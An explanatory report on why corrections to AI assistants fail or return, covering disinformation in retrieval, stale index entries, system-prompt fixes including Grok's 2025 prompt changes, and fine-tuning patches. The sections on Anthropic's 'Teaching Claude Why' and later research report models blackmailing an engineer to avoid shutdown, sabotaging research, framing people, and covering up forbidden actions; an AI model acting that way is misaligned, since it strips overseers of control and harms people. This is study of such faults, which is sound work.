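Much of the gap between the 33% and 5% repetition rates probably comes from the prompts and the scoring. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts took the false claim for granted or tried to elicit it, and some included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful. Its 33% reflects how chatbots respond when pushed toward a false claim, while the 5% is closer to what a curious reader would get. The difference in chatbots may also contribute to the gap.

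The two studies differ much less on how often Pravda pages turned up in answers, which is what a blocklist would affect. Alyukov and colleagues found that all 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites were responses to narrow questions, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. They also asked three questions about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of those answers linked to Pravda. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with links and Grok produced the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none.

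Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Someone who searches for an invented event will mostly find pages by the people who invented it, because journalists don't usually report that nothing happened. Restricted access to reliable sources makes the shortage worse. FDD points out that many Western newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free to read.

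These explanations lead to different advice about blocklists. If the trouble comes from a network that floods the web, an operator needs a constantly updated list, perhaps with rules that recognise new sites by their content or owner. Even a perfect list won't supply a good source if the trouble comes from data voids, so the operator needs a reliable page on the topic or a model that reports when it found none. Both explanations can be true, and NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

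*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested a blocklist directly, in an analysis of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large that the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned. The researchers chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude stated the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers.

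The researchers then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. With the list, the sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. But this had no clear benefit for the reader, since the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a change of twenty percentage points. The questions also came from data voids, where blocking is least likely to help.

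The researchers had to read Claude's answers, not just check the links, to work out which sources it had used, because only one of its two ways of searching the web produced citations. They also needed to repeat questions, because the answers could vary. When they asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, its answers ranged from saying it had found no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

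Ordinary questions carry much less risk. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Even on questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with its narratives, and the rate was lower for general questions about Ukraine. NewsGuard's 33% is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but its objection to blocklists still holds, because new domains get around a list of addresses however rarely users ask the questions that lead to them.

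Operators also don't always block the addresses they know. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Three produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after retrieving pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions.

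### Old versions beside new ones

Sometimes the author corrects the source. If the blogger fixes the post about Farrant and the crawler saves the new version without deleting the old one, the index contains two almost identical versions.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm old versions do. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then wrote 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They also built a search engine whose index contained past and present versions of the articles.

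When the search ignored dates, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

The researchers then tested how models handle an outdated passage. They gave each model the current date and the date of every document, and told it to prefer the latest information. Given one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Adding one outdated passage cut correct answers to 81% and raised wrong ones to 15%. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 77% correct to 54%.

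The order of the passages also mattered, with opposite effects on the two models. Llama answered 88% correctly with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first, while Qwen's score rose from 41% to 62%. An operator who arranged passages to suit one model could therefore make answers worse by switching to the other, even if the index stayed the same. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle dates better.

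Yadav removed the dates. He stored a fact, such as a software setting, and then a second version that differed only in its value, so the text gave no indication of which was current. He then asked a small Qwen model with ordinary retrieval for the current value. The model gave the old value in 5–30% of cases, depending on the type of fact, when it could decline to answer, and in 15–40% when it had to answer.

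Yadav proposes storing each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and retiring the old value when a new one arrives for the same subject and relation. With this rule, the model gave the old value in at most 3% of cases. But Yadav makes the product he tested, each test had only 20 to 30 scenarios, and the facts followed simple templates. A system that had to extract "Farrant's role in the trial" from ordinary journalism would probably make more mistakes.

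Preferring the newest version can backfire for a blocked document. If another site republishes the false post a week after the correction, the accusation becomes the most recent statement about Farrant. A system that ranks by date would move it up, and one that follows Yadav's rule might retire the correct fact. Recency helps when the facts have changed, as with a new software setting, but Farrant's role in the trial never changed.

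### What deletion leaves behind

Even if the engineers delete the blog post and every copy of it from the index, the assistant may still have text that it made from the post. Some systems write a short summary of each long document and store it separately to make searching faster. A summary such as "Profile of Odile Farrant, surveyor convicted of fraud" has its own entry and its own vector, so deleting the post does not delete the summary unless the software records which document each summary came from.

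The material can also remain in saved prompts and answers. An operator may save the answers to common questions and serve them again without a new search. Some systems also keep a processed copy of a long prompt to avoid processing it again for every question. If that prompt contained the blog post, the model continues to receive the post until the copy expires. The material can also remain in an open conversation, because the software usually sends earlier messages to the model with each new question. A reader who asked about Farrant before the deletion could ask a follow-up an hour later and get the accusation again.

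Deleting material from the index also leaves the model's weights unchanged. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without fine-tuning, the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word without using search. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

Repeated archiving doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce the content. Common Crawl also saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site called Reliable Russian News, and the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Developers filter their training data, and models memorise only some of what remains. Still, an operator who deletes a document and sees the claim return should ask the question again with retrieval switched off. If the model still makes the claim, no change to the index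 will remove it.

### When reports of a fault become its source

News coverage of a bad answer can put that answer into the search index. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that when users asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the internet. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and used that in its answer.

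A blocklist would have been a poor remedy for the surname fault. Newspapers and ordinary users repeat a chatbot's embarrassing answer to criticise or laugh at it, so the words appear on reputable sites as well as bad ones. To block every repetition, xAI would have had to exclude much of the news and a good part of X. More coverage would also have given the search more pages to find.

xAI changed the model's instructions instead. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text warned that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. The company later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first version left room for users to request a search. The pages about MechaHitler stayed where they were, so the repair depends on the model following that instruction every time.

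The news site could create the same loop by apologising. If it publishes an article headed "Our assistant wrongly called Odile Farrant a convicted fraudster", the next import adds the article to the index. A search for her name will then find a page from a trusted source with her name next to the accusation, and the passage the model receives may not include the word "wrongly". The editors can keep the apology out of the index, or they can word it so that any excerpt is safe: "Odile Farrant gave evidence at the trial as a witness. She has no criminal record."

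## What happens to a fix written into the system prompt?

Operators often try a new line in the system prompt first, as xAI did with Grok's surname. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, pointed out in Fortune (2025) that changing the prompt can alter an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update. Operators can delete the line if they regret it. Anyone on the team can read it and see what it is for, which isn't true of a change to the weights.

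Anyone with access to the system prompt can delete or contradict the fix as quickly as it was added. The model receives the fix along with many other instructions and may not follow it. Products that use a different prompt don't get the fix, and a new model may respond differently to the same words.

### Competing instructions

Prompts grow as operators add a line for each new fault. To test how this affects compliance, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay in *Prompt Design at Scale*. The rules included a word count, a set closing sentence, and words to include or avoid, and a program checked each one. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays when given 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No model followed all 80 rules in more than 2% of its essays.

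An operator who adds one line about Odile Farrant doesn't need the model to follow all 80 rules, only that one. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how often single rules hold when a prompt contains up to twelve. Across 15 models, the average fitted

share of rules followed = 72% × 0.922^(k − 1),

where k is the number of rules. A rule on its own held 72% of the time, and a rule that shared the prompt with seven others held about 41% of the time. The larger sets did not contain harder rules, so the drop came from the number. Letting the model correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, postponed the collapse by only one or two rules.

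Many of these rules were deliberately awkward, such as writing an essay without a certain letter, and they came in an ordinary prompt rather than a system prompt. The news site's line about Farrant is much easier to follow, so it should fail far less often. But a fix that passed its test in a short prompt may still fail after colleagues add twenty more lines, even if the wording of the fix hasn't changed.

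A long conversation can weaken an instruction too. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models broke at least one constraint in 36.6% of conversations that pressured them over several turns, but in 1.2% of single requests.

Changing the model can also change where an instruction works best. Eliav moved the same 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Claude Haiku's compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points, while Gemini Flash's fell by 8.7.

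### Prohibitions

Many prompt fixes forbid something. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested prohibitions on Qwen 2.5 7B, the small model that Commey also used. The model had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word. For "The capital of France is", the instructions forbade "Paris". Rana first measured P, the probability that the model would use the forbidden word if nobody had forbidden it. With the prohibition in place, the chance of a violation roughly followed

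chance of violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P)).

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when P was below 0.2 and in 44% when P was 0.8 or more. The prohibition was therefore least reliable for the words the model was most likely to use, which are the ones an operator has reason to forbid.

In 27% of the failures, naming the forbidden word in the prohibition made the word more likely than before. In most failures, the prohibition made the word less likely, but not by enough to prevent it.

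This test was hard because the model had to answer in one word and the best one was forbidden. An assistant can usually say something else, and the news site's line gives it a true statement to use, that Farrant was a witness. A line such as "Never say that Odile Farrant was convicted of fraud" would put the accusation in every prompt and offer no alternative.

A prohibition can also suppress only the exact words it lists. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed specific words. The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, than in text the same system wrote without the prohibition. But the companion used other sensory words at more than twice the rate of the people who chatted with it. The instructions also banned ellipses, which still appeared in 13% of its replies to users.

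If an operator must keep certain words out, a filter is safer than an instruction in the system prompt. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using any of a list of related words. When the models weren't told about the list, only 25% to 34% of their descriptions followed the rules. Telling them to avoid the listed words reduced violations substantially, and software that blocked the words during generation nearly eliminated violations. With the blocking software, one small model followed the rules in up to 98.5% of cases.

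### Grok's prompt in 2025

People can undo a prompt fix more easily than any model can, and xAI's repeated changes to Grok's prompt show several ways this happens.

In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, users found the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in its system prompt. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Euronews (2025) confirmed that the line was gone and that Grok was naming Musk again.

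In April, however, Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation in tests, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that the company might be using other controls, such as fine-tuning. Chance variation or different search results could also have changed the answers.

In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when users asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and restored the earlier prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes".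 It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did not disclose what the change was or who made it, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. Grok itself told users that its instructions were to treat the claim as real, but a model can invent such an account. On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suspected a side effect of the same change, which xAI had not confirmed by 19 May.

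On 6 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" claims "as long as they are well substantiated", according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. On 8 July, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI disabled the account that afternoon and later removed the line from Grok 3's prompt.

Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", CBS News reported. Willison (2025) guessed that the lines from 6 July were to blame. But xAI's own statement, which came late on Friday 11 July, blamed a set of retired instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code had started adding them to the instructions Grok received. They were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

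xAI said that it had run experiments to find which of the retired lines did the damage. It identified three, including one that told Grok to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering. In a thread full of extremist posts, that instruction favoured more of the same.

Outsiders could not check this account. Willison could not find the retired line about not being "afraid to offend people who are politically correct" in the history of the published prompts. The lines from 6 July were also live on 8 July, so both sets may have contributed. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk also partly blamed the model. On 12 July he wrote that hours of work on the prompt had not solved the problem because "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's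 xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reported.

Field's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* (The Verge, 15 July) reported that xAI had briefly removed the permission for politically incorrect claims and then put it back. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported instead that xAI seemed to have removed it.

The reporters may have been looking at different prompts. xAI publishes prompts for both its chat assistant and its account on X, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found the permission in the prompt for the newly released Grok 4 after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's. If so, xAI fixed the prompt for Grok 3 but released Grok 4 without the fix.

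The New York Times later measured the effect of the prompt changes by asking Grok 41 political questions through the developer interface, using the prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which didn't use these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

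### Which faults came back?

The bad answers in February and May were new faults, and no earlier fix for them is known. They were regressions only in the sense that something that worked had stopped working. Babuschkin said the change that caused the February fault was meant as an improvement. xAI reverted that change, but in May someone could still change the prompt without approval.

On 8 July, instructions that xAI had retired came back into use and led to antisemitic posts. If xAI had retired them because they caused bad answers, this was a regression. But xAI has not said why it retired them, and if it was only rewriting the prompt, the posts were a new fault rather than the return of a repaired one.

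The clearest case of xAI undoing its own repair is when it restored the line permitting politically incorrect claims. But there is no report that the antisemitic posts then resumed, and xAI had blamed other lines for them after its investigation.

### What version control, review and stored tests would have caught

Version control, review and stored tests would each have helped in some of these cases. Version control saves every version of a file, with its author and date, so a team can see and reverse a change. Review requires a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. A stored test shows how a change affects the assistant's answers.

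| Change | Version control | Review | Stored test |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: line about sources on Musk and Trump | Shows the line and restores the old text | Would probably have stopped it | Catches it if someone has stored a question about disinformation on X |
| May: replies about South Africa | Restores the old text | Existed, but someone circumvented it | Almost any unrelated question could catch it |
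| 7–8 July: retired instructions | Misses it if it covers only the published prompt | Catches it only if the reviewer sees the text that the code adds | Catches it if the test includes threads with extremist posts |
| Mid-July: permission returns | Shows the line's return | Approves it if the company wants the line | Shows whether the antisemitic posts return too |

The May fault was the easiest to detect from answers alone, since a test question about a dog could have exposed it. But a test that runs only during the approval process would not have run, because whoever made the change skipped that process. xAI would have needed to test the live assistant as well, or make it technically impossible to deploy a prompt without approval.

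xAI already had tests in July. Its full statement, reproduced on a Dutch web page called *Groks instructies*, describes checks on each new model and then on the model connected to Grok's account. The model had not changed on 7 July, so testing it alone would have found nothing. The check on the connected model either did not run on the code update or missed the fault. Monitoring helped only partly, because staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July but xAI did not disable the account until 3:13 p.m.

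Afterwards, xAI deleted the retired instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Those threads would make a good regression test because they recreate the conditions in which the fault appeared. The assistant might have passed a test made up of neutral questions even with the retired instructions in place.

Publishing the prompt, one of the controls xAI had promised in May, did not reveal those lines either. Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, instead of by hand. That would keep the copy current, but the copy would still omit text that other code adds later. To catch that text, a team has to record everything the model receives and compare it with the version that reviewers approved.

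For the news site, a program can do part of this check by confirming that the sentence about Farrant is in the final prompt on every surface. It can't determine whether the model follows the sentence, so the engineers still have to ask the stored questions about her, including some late in a long conversation.

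## Why does a habit trained out of one model return in the next?

A fine-tuning patch puts the correction in the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on the system prompt. But each version of the model has its own weights. The developer trains the next version with different data and rewards, and if these still produce the habit, it comes back.

### How a patch changes the weights

Engineers can make a patch using examples or rewards. For each example, a training program slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the wanted answer more likely. Training with rewards is called reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

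Both methods adjust weights that the model also uses for other questions. Let g(a) be the direction in which to move the weights to raise the score of a chosen answer to question a fastest, where the score is the logarithm of that answer's probability. A small training step on question a moves the weights by η × g(a), where η is the step size. Its effect on the score of an answer to another question, b, is roughly

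change for b = η × (g(a) · g(b)).

The dot again means the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the news site's engineers trained it to answer "Who is Odile Farrant?" by saying that she was a witness. With a step size of 0.01 and invented directions, the changes would be:

| Question, with the answer "a witness at the trial" | Direction | Change in score |
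|---|---|---|
| "Who is Odile Farrant?" | (3, 1) | +0.10 |
| The same question in Polish | (1, −3) | 0 |
| A question about the unrelated Farrant in the next town | (2, 1) | +0.07 |

This patch is too narrow, because a reader who asks in Polish still gets the accusation. It's also too broad, because the model is now more likely to say that the other Farrant gave evidence at a trial he had nothing to do with. The engineers can add Polish examples and examples about the other Farrant. But they can't list every question, and the method doesn't limit the change to the ones they had in mind.

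Even a patch that avoids both failures can disappear at the next model update. If the developer continues training from the patched weights, part of it may remain.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This harmless habit is the best-documented example of a trained habit that spread and then passed to the next model. It came from training for a product feature, not a fix, but it shows what can happen when developers reward a behaviour in only one situation.

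OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

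A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and a second investigation found where the creatures were most common. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the assistant, and one option was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The Nerdy system prompt partly explained this, since it told the model to be playful with language. To find out whether training had contributed, staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it unintentionally gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in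 the audit.

That did not explain the third of mentions that came from outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so staff tracked how often creatures appeared with and without that prompt during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In the formula above, playful answers with and without the prompt probably have similar directions, so training on one kind also changes the other.

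The habit then had a way to reach later models. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that other models, or earlier stages of training, have generated. The reward made goblins more frequent in those answers, and some of the answers went into the fine-tuning data. The next model then learned the habit by imitation, with no need for the original reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which nobody had been counting. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

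This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not describe retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward and counting how often it mentions goblins, which would settle the question. Some other reward could have increased the use of creature words both with and without the prompt. Still, the reward audit and the fine-tuning data both support OpenAI's explanation, and no rival explanation accounts as well for the concentration of creature words in one personality.

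### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users saw goblins as rarely as everyone else after that, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. The other third would have remained because retiring a personality removes a prompt but does not change the model's weights.

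OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured them. These changes address the cause more directly, but they affect only models trained afterwards. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. With the model already trained, OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to a report quoted on Slashdot, the instruction appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5, but not in the instructions for earlier models in the same file.

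PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who reported that the goblins and gremlins continued after the update. One post on X is weak evidence, but it fits Rana's finding that prohibitions failed most often on the words a model was most likely to use. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, for people who enjoyed the creatures. The command would have little purpose if the habit were gone from the weights.

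It isn't clear whether later models kept the habit, because OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5 and there seem to be no published counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. Removing the reward and filtering the data should have helped, but a filter for known creature words would miss any new creature the model overused, just as the first search for "goblin" missed mentions of pigeons.

With more serious faults too, a large developer may already be training its next model when it discovers the problem in the current one, so it has to check both models. Such faults may also be harder to measure. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins, but flattery, which led the company to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, has no single word to search for.

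The news site could create a similar loop on a small scale. Suppose it fine-tunes its next assistant on saved answers from the current one, and the software saves each draft before the output filter checks it. The drafts that accuse Farrant of fraud would then become training examples, although no reader saw them. To prevent this, the engineers would have to run the filter over the training data too.

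### When a patch fixes only the test

Developers who don't know the source of a habit, or can't remove it, often train directly against the bad behaviour. How broadly the correction applies then depends on the examples they choose. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several choices of examples at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*.

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

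Most of the experiments gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training and then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
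| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Surprisingly, a model trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the test still misbehaved in 15% of cases. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers had Claude write the training answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the better reasoning seems to have made the difference.

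On the test, training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test worked as well as training on 3 million tokens of advice. But in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour, training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this makes training on the test risky. The test score improves, so developers can no longer rely on it to detect the broader problem, which remains.

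A similar pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

The advice had little effect without careful editing. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote every answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly better than the 22% without any training. The subject of the conversations was the same, so nearly all of the benefit came from the quality of the answers rather than from training on material unlike the test.

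In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material was aimed at blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. That stage also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would survive training for an unrelated purpose, such as writing better code.

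The effect of safety training can depend on the assistant's name. In the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Many companies rename the models they rent, so a developer who tests a model only under its original name could overestimate how well the safety training works in those companies' products.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider narrow training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific trick that gets around a model's safeguards. The accusation against Farrant may be such a problem. But if the assistant made it because it often confuses witnesses with defendants, a patch about Farrant would correct what it says about the one person who complained and leave its errors about others. The engineers can find out by asking the assistant about other witnesses in the archive before and after the patch.

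### Does broader training solve the problem?

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. Seven months after that paper, Lindsey (2026) still wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

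His post describes a team's research plans, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't contradict the experiments. Broader training can be much better than narrow training and still miss a lot. The models had also changed. Lindsey reports that newer ones can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell from their answers whether a correction has changed more than the wording.

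Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results for targeted training. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery and helping users get around safeguards. Each agent worked on one fault. It searched the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and checked the result on several public tests.

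The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' other abilities. The improvement also appeared on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse on the same tests.

These fixes may have generalized further than Anthropic's first attempt with the dilemmas because the agents used several tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports, for example, that the agents had three different tests for privacy violations. A method that only fits the style of one test is unlikely to improve results on all three. But this approach requires a fault that researchers have already studied and can measure. OpenAI had no test for the word "goblin" until a safety researcher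 happened to notice it, and there is no published test for Odile Farrant.

Engineers can't simply add a weight change from one model to a larger one, because the two have different numbers of weights. But the training method also worked on the larger models, so a developer who saves the method and the examples can apply them to each new version and may get a similar correction.

But the same examples won't necessarily have the same effect on each version. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a description of how the model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the earlier documents discussed. So if the news site applies its old patch to a new model, the model may answer the questions in the patch correctly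 but generalize differently to other questions. The engineers should repeat the tests on other witnesses and on the unrelated Farrant, even if the examples haven't changed.

### Moving a patch to a new model

Repeating the training costs money, and the original examples may be gone. Engineers can instead try to copy the weight change itself. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the old model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, then added the difference to the new model:

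difference = old model after fine-tuning − old model before fine-tuning

patched new model ≈ new model + difference.

This takes no training, only subtraction and addition for each weight. It requires two models with the same structure, and it works only if the same change has a similar effect in both.

The first test used two versions of Meta's Llama, 3.0 and 3.1, with 8 billion weights each. The difference between the weights of the raw and fine-tuned Llama 3.0 contained every change Meta's fine-tuning had made to turn the model into an assistant. The raw Llama 3.1 scored 36.4% on a test of following instructions. Adding the difference from 3.0 raised its score to 83.3%, slightly better than the 80.5% of Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1.

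On a set of hard mathematics problems, the transfer helped much less. It raised the raw Llama 3.1 from 19.3% to 29.9%, close to the fine-tuned Llama 3.0's 28.8% but far below the 50.3% of Meta's fine-tuned 3.1. An old difference can carry over what the model learned in the old fine-tuning, but not improvements the developer made later. It would presumably carry over bad habits too, so a difference that contained both a useful correction and a fondness for goblins could transfer both to a new model.

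In an experiment closer to a patch, Lin and colleagues trained the Llama 3.0 assistant on about 16,700 Turkish examples, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8% to 43.2%. The newer assistant, Llama 3.1, scored only 27.7% without such training, so a team that updated the model without reapplying the patch would have lost more than the patch had gained. Adding the weight changes from the Llama 3.0 training to Llama 3.1 raised its score to 43.2%. In Malagasy, the same procedure raised Llama 3.1's score from 27.6% to 32.3%.

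To find out when a transfer works, the researchers turned to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published copies saved during its pretraining. They treated five of these copies as successive versions, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples, and moved the differences between them. The last copy's scores on a test of school mathematics were:

| Difference added to the last copy | Score |
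|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From early in the first stage of pretraining | 19.6% |
| From the middle of the first stage | 17.3% |
| From the end of the first stage | 70.3% |
| From the middle of the second stage | 77.1% |
| None, but fine-tuned directly | 75.5% |

Transferring the changes from the nearest version worked slightly better than fine-tuning the last version directly, but transferring them from either of the two most distant versions badly damaged the model. Lin and colleagues conclude that a transfer works best when the two versions are "linearly connected", which roughly means that no model on the straight line between their weights performs badly. Stronger models also benefited more from transferred changes.

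Version numbers don't show whether two models are close enough for a patch to transfer, because the numbering can look the same whether the developer trained the new model from the old one's weights or from scratch. A team therefore has to test a transferred patch on unrelated tasks as well as on the fault. If the team only asked the patched model about Farrant, it might not notice that the model could no longer do arithmetic.

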